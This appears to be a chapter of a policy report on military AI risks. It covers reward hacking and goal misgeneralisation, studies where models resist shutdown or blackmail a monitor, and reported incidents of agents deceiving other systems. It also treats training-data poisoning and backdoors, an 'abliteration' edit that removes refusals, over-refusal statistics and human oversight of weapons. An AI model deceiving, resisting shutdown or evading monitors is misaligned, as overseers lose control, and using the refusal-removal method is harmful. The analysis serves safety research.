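The best-known military story of this kind is a thought experiment that news outlets around the world reported as a real test. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. It lost points when its operator refused permission to strike, as sometimes happened, so it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's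 orders. Following the news reports, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one.

The scenario of a drone attacking its operator is sound as a thought experiment. If the reward counts only destroyed missile sites, the operator's veto is an obstacle, and blocking one way around the veto leaves the others open. But we can't tell from it how likely the outcome is. A simulated drone could attack its operator only if programmers had included an operator and a tower as things it could attack, and it would have to discover by chance during training that doing so increased its reward. A designer could also remove the incentive by giving no points for a strike without permission, although the drone might then learn to get permission by sending misleading reports.

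### When the goal matched only in training

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. CNAS describes an agent trained to run obstacle courses in a video game and collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the course. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand edge. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards on every training course, so training did not favour either goal.

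The vehicle-spotter that learned to flag anything driving in a column has the same fault, and the test in the contract might not reveal it. A network that flagged every vehicle in a column and nothing else would meet the specification if at least 95% of the military trucks in the test footage drove in columns and at most 2% of the other vehicles did. More footage from the same highway wouldn't help. The engineers need footage that shows whether the network is detecting military trucks or columns, such as lone military trucks and columns of civilian cars, but they won't know to collect it unless they suspect that the network relies on columns.

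In war, a machine's objective is likely to diverge from the commander's intent. An enemy that loses columns to drones will stop driving in columns, and civilians who flee a town often leave in one, so a column becomes a less reliable sign of the enemy.

### Why more capability can make it worse

When the objective is wrong, better engineering can increase the harm. Suppose a network flags vehicles travelling in columns, and 300 civilian vehicles leave a town that way. If the network recognises 60% of them, it wrongly flags 180. A better camera and a larger network raise recognition to 95%, and the software then wrongly flags 285.

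More capable systems can also find more shortcuts. A weak code-writing model may fail its tests, while a stronger one may find a way to edit them. Capable agents also work for longer without help, so their errors compound. CNAS contrasts a merely imperfect logistics program, which wastes some effort, with a misaligned one, which could create systematic weaknesses by steadily optimising for the wrong thing and is more likely to resist correction.

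More capable models do not always misbehave more. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 performed better but were unusually prone to exploiting rewards, while later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less, after developers had worked on the problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, larger models also complied with the law of armed conflict far more often than small ones, mainly because the small ones failed to detect that a legal constraint applied, a form of unreliability that greater capability does reduce.

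### Deception and force, but only with authority

Training a military model to deceive or help with an attack only when authorised is hard, because the same words can be right in one context and wrong in another. A false statement about where a convoy is going is sound practice in a message meant for the enemy to intercept, but a serious offence in a report to headquarters.

To teach the difference, trainers would need many pairs of examples that differ only in who has approved what. Even then, the model receives only text, and "the general has cleared this" reads the same whether or not it is true. Something outside the model, such as a login tied to a clearance, has to establish who is asking. CNAS notes that leading developers now write explicit specifications that rank whose instructions take priority, and warns that authorised deception could spread to situations where nobody authorised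 it.

Refusing a legitimate request and complying with an illegitimate one are therefore both errors to measure. As with the detector's threshold, crude ways of reducing one error tend to increase the other.

### How often models refuse military work

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) measured how often models refuse military questions. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected models to refuse. The researchers tested 31 public models and 3 military ones. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the questions, Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2%, GPT-5.2 4.2% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that public models are inadequate for military use.

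*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older or smaller models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Most models refused none of the questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%.

How each team chose its questions explains much of the gap. The veterans picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, whereas Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to keep violence out. In an ordinary week, a staff officer would presumably meet a refusal rate between the two figures. But those refusals may come at bad moments. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off filters in some models, even when the question was about the rules for holding fire.

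Further training on military material (fine-tuning) doesn't by itself change this. EdgeRunner 20B is a military-tuned version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and both answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on doctrine, government documents and a decade of defence news, and then on preferences between answers. The model did well on defence questions and stayed competitive on general ones. Fine-tuning can evidently add military knowledge with little loss of general performance, but a model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to answer.

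To remove refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues edited EdgeRunner 20B directly. The technique, called abliteration, averages the model's internal activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. The difference gives a direction r that is associated with refusing. The edit then removes from each relevant matrix of parameters W the part that writes along that direction:

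W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In practice the researchers searched for how strongly to apply this in each layer. One version of the model answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions and lost an average of 2% on other military tasks. Pushing the answer rate to 93% cost 14%.

The edit doesn't teach the model anything about authority. The prompts used to find r were general harmful requests with no military content, and the edited models refused fewer of those too. The first version refused 57% of them and the second refused 10%. FitzGerald and colleagues regard abliteration as a stopgap and would rather train military models from an early stage without the examples that cause refusals, while keeping safety behaviours that don't obstruct a mission. That would reduce the first error, but their tests don't measure the second, so they can't show whether the resulting model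 would help someone with no right to ask.

### How well models keep to the rules

Knowing the rules is easier than applying them. In the tests by Johns and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option only restates the proportionality rule. A model can answer correctly without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

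Li and colleagues came closer to testing the judgement itself. In January and February 2026, they asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Language models graded the answers against checklists written by three experts in military law. The share of legally compliant decisions ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, so small differences at the top mean little, but the gap between large and small models is too wide for this overlap to explain.

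Compressing the small model Llama-3.2-3B to save memory reduced its compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. The compressed version, which stored parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, took 17 seconds per decision instead of 27. If an army tests only the full model and then compresses it to fit a soldier's tablet, it won't know how well the fielded version complies.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusing and complying are "completely decoupled". The three leading commercial models offer some support for this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less. Across all nine models, however, the two are correlated. The commercial models refused 8–18% of scenarios and complied in 85–92% of decisions, while the three small models refused under 2% and complied in 31–39%. Size and quality of training probably drive both rates, so the correlation doesn't show that refusals cause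 compliance. Li and colleagues have better evidence in the geography of the refusals. The commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the comparably violent scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old models. Every model chose civilian targets in some runs. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average simulated civilian toll that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after one decision would have missed this increase.

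### Does reward exploitation spread?

A model that cheats on coding tests is a nuisance, but it would be much more worrying if learning to cheat there also made it deceive or sabotage elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of exploiting rewards in harmless tasks, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid shutdown. The researchers called the evidence preliminary and asked for more realistic tests.

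*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. Most models learned to exploit the loopholes, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, models had a chance to frame a colleague. Olmo 7B, a small model, did so in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random starting point. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed.

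In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. As the model began to cheat, it also misbehaved more on unrelated tests, including by using blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

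They could prevent the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. One explanation is that the model then doesn't learn to treat itself as a rule-breaker. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the same method in their models, so it isn't dependable. In military training, where developers would have to reward deception on purpose, presenting the deception as an authorised duty may still help to stop it spreading.

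Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the same message before the coding training, using about 56,000 invented documents that described such exploits as useful to developers. The model endorsed the idea in interviews and defended it in debate. After the coding training, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 on a combined measure compared with 0.25–0.36. A military model that recites the rules of engagement perfectly, and even argues for them, could also behave badly after later training.

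A small amount of bad training data may be enough to teach a model to exploit its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, a study of a simple mathematical task, models learned to do this when as little as 1% of their training examples contained reward exploitation, and reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior.

Critics reply that researchers build scenarios in which misbehaviour is the obvious next move. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also by AISI researchers, compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that both fields attributed human traits too readily and relied too much on anecdote. CNAS accepts that some scenarios are unrealistic, but answers that misbehaviour in a contrived setting is still a failure and limits what developers can promise about any other setting.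 That is correct, but it does not show how often the failure would occur in use. This is harder to estimate when models detect that they are being tested.

Researchers have therefore started to look outside the laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects cases from users' public reports. Common Dreams puts the total at nearly 700 between October 2025 and March 2026. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Code told Google's Gemini that a user had a hearing impairment, to get it to transcribe a video. Such reports show that ordinary users encounter this behaviour, but not how often, because users don't post about uneventful sessions and some will have mistaken an error for scheming. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its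 task and concealed something, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in a later test by AISI itself, an agent used sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour to try to get its code accepted by a real, outside software maintainer, without specific instructions to do so. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no sign of harm. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. These occurred in 10 of the runs, and 17 of them came from one model, Mythos 5.

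None of these cases comes from a military deployment, and CNAS found only limited research on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely. It gives two reasons to suspect they do. War keeps producing situations that training didn't cover, and the text that models learn from contains many stories of military AI turning on its operators, including Hamilton's since 2023.

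## What an adversary can do to the system

If vehicle-spotting software has learned to look for columns instead of trucks, it fails whenever civilians drive in a column. An enemy who discovers this fault can trigger it deliberately every day, on whichever road matters most.

An enemy can make a system fail more often by choosing the conditions in which it works worst. Engineers can estimate how often a self-driving car will fail by sampling ordinary roads, because nobody arranges the conditions there to confuse it. Suppose the vehicle-spotter misses 1% of military trucks in 95% of the test footage and 60% in the other 5%, which shows trucks under netting at dusk. It misses about 4% overall, which satisfies a contract that allows 5%. If the enemy notices that trucks under netting at dusk tend to survive and starts moving 80% of its trucks that way, the unchanged software will miss about 48%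 of all the enemy's trucks. The enemy can discover this weakness by counting which trucks come back, without understanding neural networks.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of the Excalibur artillery shell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The shell steers by satellite signals and uses no machine learning.

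### Decoys and camouflage

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. Suppose the drone unit runs its detector on the strict setting without checks, which gives 70 correct flags and 20 false ones a day. If the enemy adds 50 inflatable trucks and the software flags 70% of them, the unit gets 35 more false flags, and the share of correct ones falls from 78% to 56%. Those 35 flags waste drones but put no civilians at risk.

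Disguise can be more dangerous for civilians. If the enemy makes its trucks look like civilian trucks, the unit must either miss them or lower its threshold for flagging targets and flag more real civilian trucks. The unit then gets less safety for any given level of effectiveness.

Paul Scharre describes a small trial of deception in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used footage of US Marines walking around to train a system to detect people, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed the box, but a trial with eight people and one system is too small to establish a general failure rate.

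A second type of sensor can expose a decoy, since an inflatable truck has no warm engine, but the enemy can put a heater in it. The more general defence is to keep retraining the software on recent footage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian engineers do this continually. It reports that AI spots decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main problems for target-recognition software. Both claims are plausible, because a freshly retrained network may spot decoys better than a tired person until the enemy changes them.

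### Jamming, and autonomy as an answer

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise on the same frequencies. Spoofing sends false navigation signals so that a drone or shell miscalculates its position. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200–300 metres, so a drone tends to lose contact with its pilot just before it hits.

Jamming is easy to notice. The VGI-9, a common Ukrainian guidance kit, shows the pilot the signal-to-noise ratio. Jamming also causes problems for the side that does it. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, and Kostiuk and colleagues say that units may have to coordinate their jamming down to platoon level.

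A drone that can guide itself over the last stretch of its flight doesn't need a radio link for that stretch. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target in the image while another steers. If the software locks on from a kilometre away, the drone can fly through a 300-metre zone of jamming without input from its pilot. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a $50–100 module for this. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says it would have been impossible without the software.

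Longer-range drones can also lose satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images.

CSIS reports that self-guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. A unit needs about seven drones per hit on average at a 15% success rate and between one and two at 75%, which roughly fits the study's statement that one or two drones now achieve what previously took eight or nine. Self-guidance helps highly skilled pilots much less because they already succeed 30–50% of the time by hand. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a British forces broadcaster's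 figure that AI targeting makes even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective.

These numbers come from officials, operators and companies with products to sell, not from a controlled comparison, and even the baseline is uncertain. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rate of 70–80% is only about double that. "Success" is also loosely defined, since the drone can be expected to hit a tank but not a particular weak point on it.

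Pilots' opinions vary too. One with the call sign Bandera told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on rough ground. It has still spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 in short-range drones and 2026 in mid-range ones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys that spring. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, mostly with AI guidance. Use on that scale suggests commanders find the guidance useful, whatever its true hit rate.

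### What the pilot gives up

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. If a bus pulls up beside the target in that time, a pilot may be able to steer the drone away, but only if the link still works. An ordinary drone that loses its link usually crashes or misses, while a self-guided one carries on and strikes, so the software is most useful when nobody can call off the attack.

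The software may also take over part of the choice of target. Ukraine's position is that a human must make any decision to strike. But Mex says the guidance system has cars, motorcycles and other objects in its memory, and that if the pilot marks a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the system will adjust to the car. The pilot has then chosen to attack something there, but the software selects the object, which could matter a great deal if two cars are close together.

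On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts quoted in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said it selected its own target there, most likely propane tanks, and crashed into a wall on the way. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The drone had no antennas, so Ukraine couldn't jam its control link and Russia couldn't recall it. People had still chosen the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack, so a better-aligned drone would only have carried out their plan more accurately.

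An army can counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video without any radio signal. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact. Some newer drones can work with or without a pilot. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) describes the Bumblebee, a US-made drone in Ukrainian service, as able to do both, including under jamming.

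### Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

Developers usually respond to a new decoy by retraining the model, but this gives the enemy a chance to poison it by corrupting the examples it learns from. Some Ukrainian developers train on images from social media, where anyone can post. Others use recent combat footage, in which the enemy controls much of what the camera records. If an enemy gets enough mislabelled pictures of its own trucks into the data, the next version of the software may ignore those trucks.

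An adversary can corrupt a language model by adding a small number of documents to its training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. At every size, about 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input, although the largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding more clean data is therefore not enough to prevent the attack. Gibberish is a crude effect, however, and a subtler one, such as slanting intelligence summaries, might take more documents.

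A phrase that switches on hidden behaviour is called a trigger or backdoor. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic built models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared and then acted harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Because the researchers planted the triggers themselves, the experiment shows how hard a trigger is to remove but does not measure how many models contain one.

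Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains it, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. Developers are more likely to find it if they record where every batch of data came from, keep a trusted set of footage that never enters training, and compare the model with another trained on different data. These measures take staff and time. Developers may also have to reject footage of uncertain origin, which could be the only footage they have of the enemy's newest vehicle.

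### Theft and attacks through suppliers

Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing except odd network traffic or, later, a sudden drop in performance. A thief might copy the files or use model extraction, which means sending the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers. In war, the enemy can also capture the model by picking up a drone that failed to explode.

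Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer module in Russia's Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the types of target it had learned to attack. An army that has an enemy's model can test disguises on it in private and use only the ones that fool it, so the enemy would not see the failed attempts.

Encryption is the main protection. CSIS found that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware in weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. The VGI-9 also requires a PIN before each mission. These measures cost little money, but a soldier who enters the wrong PIN under fire can't use the drone either.

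An adversary can attack a system through a supplier before the army receives it. Most military AI contains parts from outside suppliers, such as pre-trained models, code libraries and chips, and someone who corrupts one of these can compromise every product built on it. Ukrainian engineers use open-source software and existing vision models because both are cheap and quick to adapt. That makes sense for a drone that will fly once, and checking every component could cost more than the drone itself.

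Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a US Navy officer, proposes a standard "bill of materials" for each model, listing its training data, borrowed components, software and security test results. Such a list would not reveal a hidden flaw, but once someone found one, the Pentagon could quickly identify which systems contained it. Suppliers would have to do the paperwork and disclose things they may prefer to keep secret. (A supplier's power to switch a model off is a separate problem.)

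### Compromised or misaligned?

If the vehicle-spotter ignores trucks with a white stripe, it may be compromised, because an enemy poisoned its training data. It may instead be misaligned, because every striped truck in the training footage happened to be friendly. The operator isn't alerted to the striped trucks in either case.

The same checks can catch both deliberate and accidental faults. Testing on striped trucks exposes the fault whatever its cause, and a second model trained on other footage may also expose it. Records of the training data help because they include the faulty examples, whether an enemy or a careless labeller added them. CNAS also recommends exercises in which a team plays the part of a model working against its operators, to see whether safeguards would contain the damage. A safeguard that stops a model from sending files outside the network works regardless of what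 caused the attempt.

The cause of the fault affects how engineers must respond. If the stripe was a coincidence, they can add footage of striped enemy trucks and retrain. If an enemy planted it, the engineers also have to find out how, check every other system that used the data, and assume that the enemy will exploit the fault at the worst moment. Accidental faults appear at times unrelated to the enemy's plans, at least until the enemy discovers them.

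### What system security costs

An army can keep a model on a network isolated from the internet. This makes remote theft and tampering much harder but slows every update. Suppose the enemy changes its decoys every four weeks and engineers need one week to retrain the model. A connected system is out of date a quarter of the time. If carrying the update to an isolated network and checking it there takes two more weeks, the isolated system is out of date three quarters of the time.

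Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound, shows why it is useful to keep a system connected. Its developers need about a week to gather recordings of a new threat, and can then update every station remotely. But an attacker who gained control of the update channel could also reach every station.

The speed of approval raises similar problems. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, while Courtney reports that approval to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months. If outsiders typically find a model's worst flaw in its second month, a force that waits only 30 days will field the model before learning of the flaw, which a four-month wait would avoid. But slow approval also delays repairs, so the slower force may run a flawed version for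 months after the supplier has fixed it. A sensible system would approve fixes faster than new models.

Courtney would vary the speed of review by risk instead. Office software could pass automated checks in 72 hours, and logistics or intelligence tools already certified by one service could get a 15-day review from another. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. Courtney also wants to require deliberate attacks on the model during testing, and warns that the Pentagon could otherwise field systems that are "operationally competent yet adversarially fragile".

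*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a broader objection to haste, arguing that lowering safety and security standards to beat China would give China more weaknesses to exploit. It bases this on the history of risk standards, particularly for nuclear systems, rather than on measured attacks, and it says little about the disadvantages of waiting. But it does identify a gap in the case for fielding systems quickly, which often counts how many systems a force has fielded and not how many would still work once an enemy had studied them.

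Keeping a targeting model's workings secret gives the enemy less information to exploit, but it also means fewer outsiders can find the model's faults. CNAS favours both independent evaluators and cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove certain facts about a model's training without revealing the data. The army could also give a few security-cleared outsiders full access, though each of them is another person an enemy might recruit.

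Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An army can inspect the model, run it on an isolated network and retrain it without asking the supplier. The enemy can download the same model and practise attacking it indefinitely. Private fine-tuning makes the army's version different, but attacks developed on one model often work on closely related ones. The army would therefore have to test its version against attacks designed for the public one.

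## Human supervision at machine speed

Armed forces usually rely on a person to catch the errors that training and system security fail to prevent. For that to work in the drone unit, the operator has to see the road as well as the software's box around a truck, and understand roughly why the software flagged the truck. The operator also needs time to check, the authority to refuse, and a working way to stop an attack that has already begun.

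Speed reduces an operator's attention as well as the time to decide. Someone who has ten seconds, or who is watching eight video feeds at once, looks at the box the software has marked and not at the road around it. Trust also weakens supervision, but more slowly. After the software has been right two hundred times, an operator has little reason to examine the next flag, and a superior has little patience with an operator who keeps refusing. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that oversight of military AI often meets the requirement for a human in name only, because incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine it.

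### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Armies supervise weapons in three main ways. A person may approve each attack (a "human in the loop") or watch and step in if needed (a "human on the loop"). Or a commander may set the area, hours and types of target beforehand and leave the rest to the machine.

Suppose software proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift, and 60 of them are mistakes. A supervisor who needs four minutes to examine a target properly can examine 150, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the mistakes among them. Suppose the commander instead limits attacks to a stretch of road and a few night hours with little civilian traffic, and this rules out half of the correct targets and 50 of the 60 mistakes.

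| Form of supervision | What happens to a target nobody examines | Correct strikes | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | No strike | 135 | 3 |
| Veto | Strike | 540 | 48 |
| Limits set in advance | Strike, if within the limits | 270 | 10 |

The supervisor does the same work under approval as under a veto. The sixteenfold difference in mistaken strikes comes from the 450 targets that nobody examines.

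But requiring approval also prevents three quarters of the correct strikes, so the commander will want the supervisor to work faster. At one minute per target, the supervisor can review all 600. If such a quick check catches only 20% of the mistakes, 48 mistaken strikes go ahead, as many as under a veto, even though a rule requiring approval looks much safer.

Limits set in advance work without anyone at a screen, even when jamming cuts the radio link, but they depend on a forecast of conditions. If families start fleeing along a road on the third night of an operation, the limits will not change by themselves. Commanders can combine limits with a veto, but the veto works only while the link holds.

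Some defensive weapons have to fire too quickly for an officer to approve each shot. An anti-ship missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in about 83 seconds. If the ship must launch its interceptors within the first 50 seconds and an officer takes ten seconds to approve each one, the officer can approve only five, which is too few against twelve missiles. It makes more sense here to let the system fire unless the officer vetoes the shot, as long as nearly everything that looks like an incoming missile is one.

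### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that fires at both aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot's software classifies radar tracks partly by how they move. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

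The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the threat in Iraq. The battery crew had trained mainly on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, and the battery lacked much of its communications equipment. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

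Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. This time the screens showed a ballistic missile. According to the official account, the system had mistaken White's aircraft for one. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre instead attributes the track to interference between Patriot radars and writes that the interceptors then found the aircraft by themselves. He writes that an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it immediately fired two missiles.

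The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones. The board wanted operators to have more control.

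Both batteries had a human in the loop in some sense, since a person approved the shot at the Tornado and a person's order released the missiles that killed White. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had a poor view of the airspace and little idea of how the software went wrong. The best chance to save the Tornado probably came before the war, when someone with plenty of time could have narrowed the criteria to missiles that Iraq might plausibly fire.

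### Experiments on trust in machines

Psychologists had measured this kind of trust before 2003. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

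Professionals can be misled as well as students. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire, with no other sign of one. The pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered at least one further sign of fire that had never been there. An operator's honest recollection of having checked may therefore be wrong, which matters for inquiries as well as for cockpits.

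Workload and reliability also affect how many failures people notice. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people monitored an automated engine system while steering and managing fuel. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. When they only had to monitor the system, they caught most failures. An army that gives the drone operator other jobs because the software has been performing steadily therefore creates the conditions in which people notice the fewest failures.

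The largest experiment set in a national security context is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants answered, saw advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

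The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would err. It also compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. Still, it gives armies a reason to test whether a half-day introduction to AI makes their operators more gullible.

Trusting a machine too little can be just as harmful as trusting it too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The participants forgave the human's mistakes more readily. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members who were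 expecting an attack reported that it was descending towards them. If the crew had relied more on the system's data, everyone on board the airliner might have survived.

Good supervisors therefore trust the machine more when it is more likely to be right. One way to encourage this is to hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, a proposal by Eli Talbert that Wondrasek (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* Talbert would also require a one-sentence reason for each decision and separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the attack. These steps take time, which is easier to find when planning a strike on a depot than when responding to an incoming missile.

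### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its core requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can also exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

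The directive is more specific about engineering. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must examine it again.

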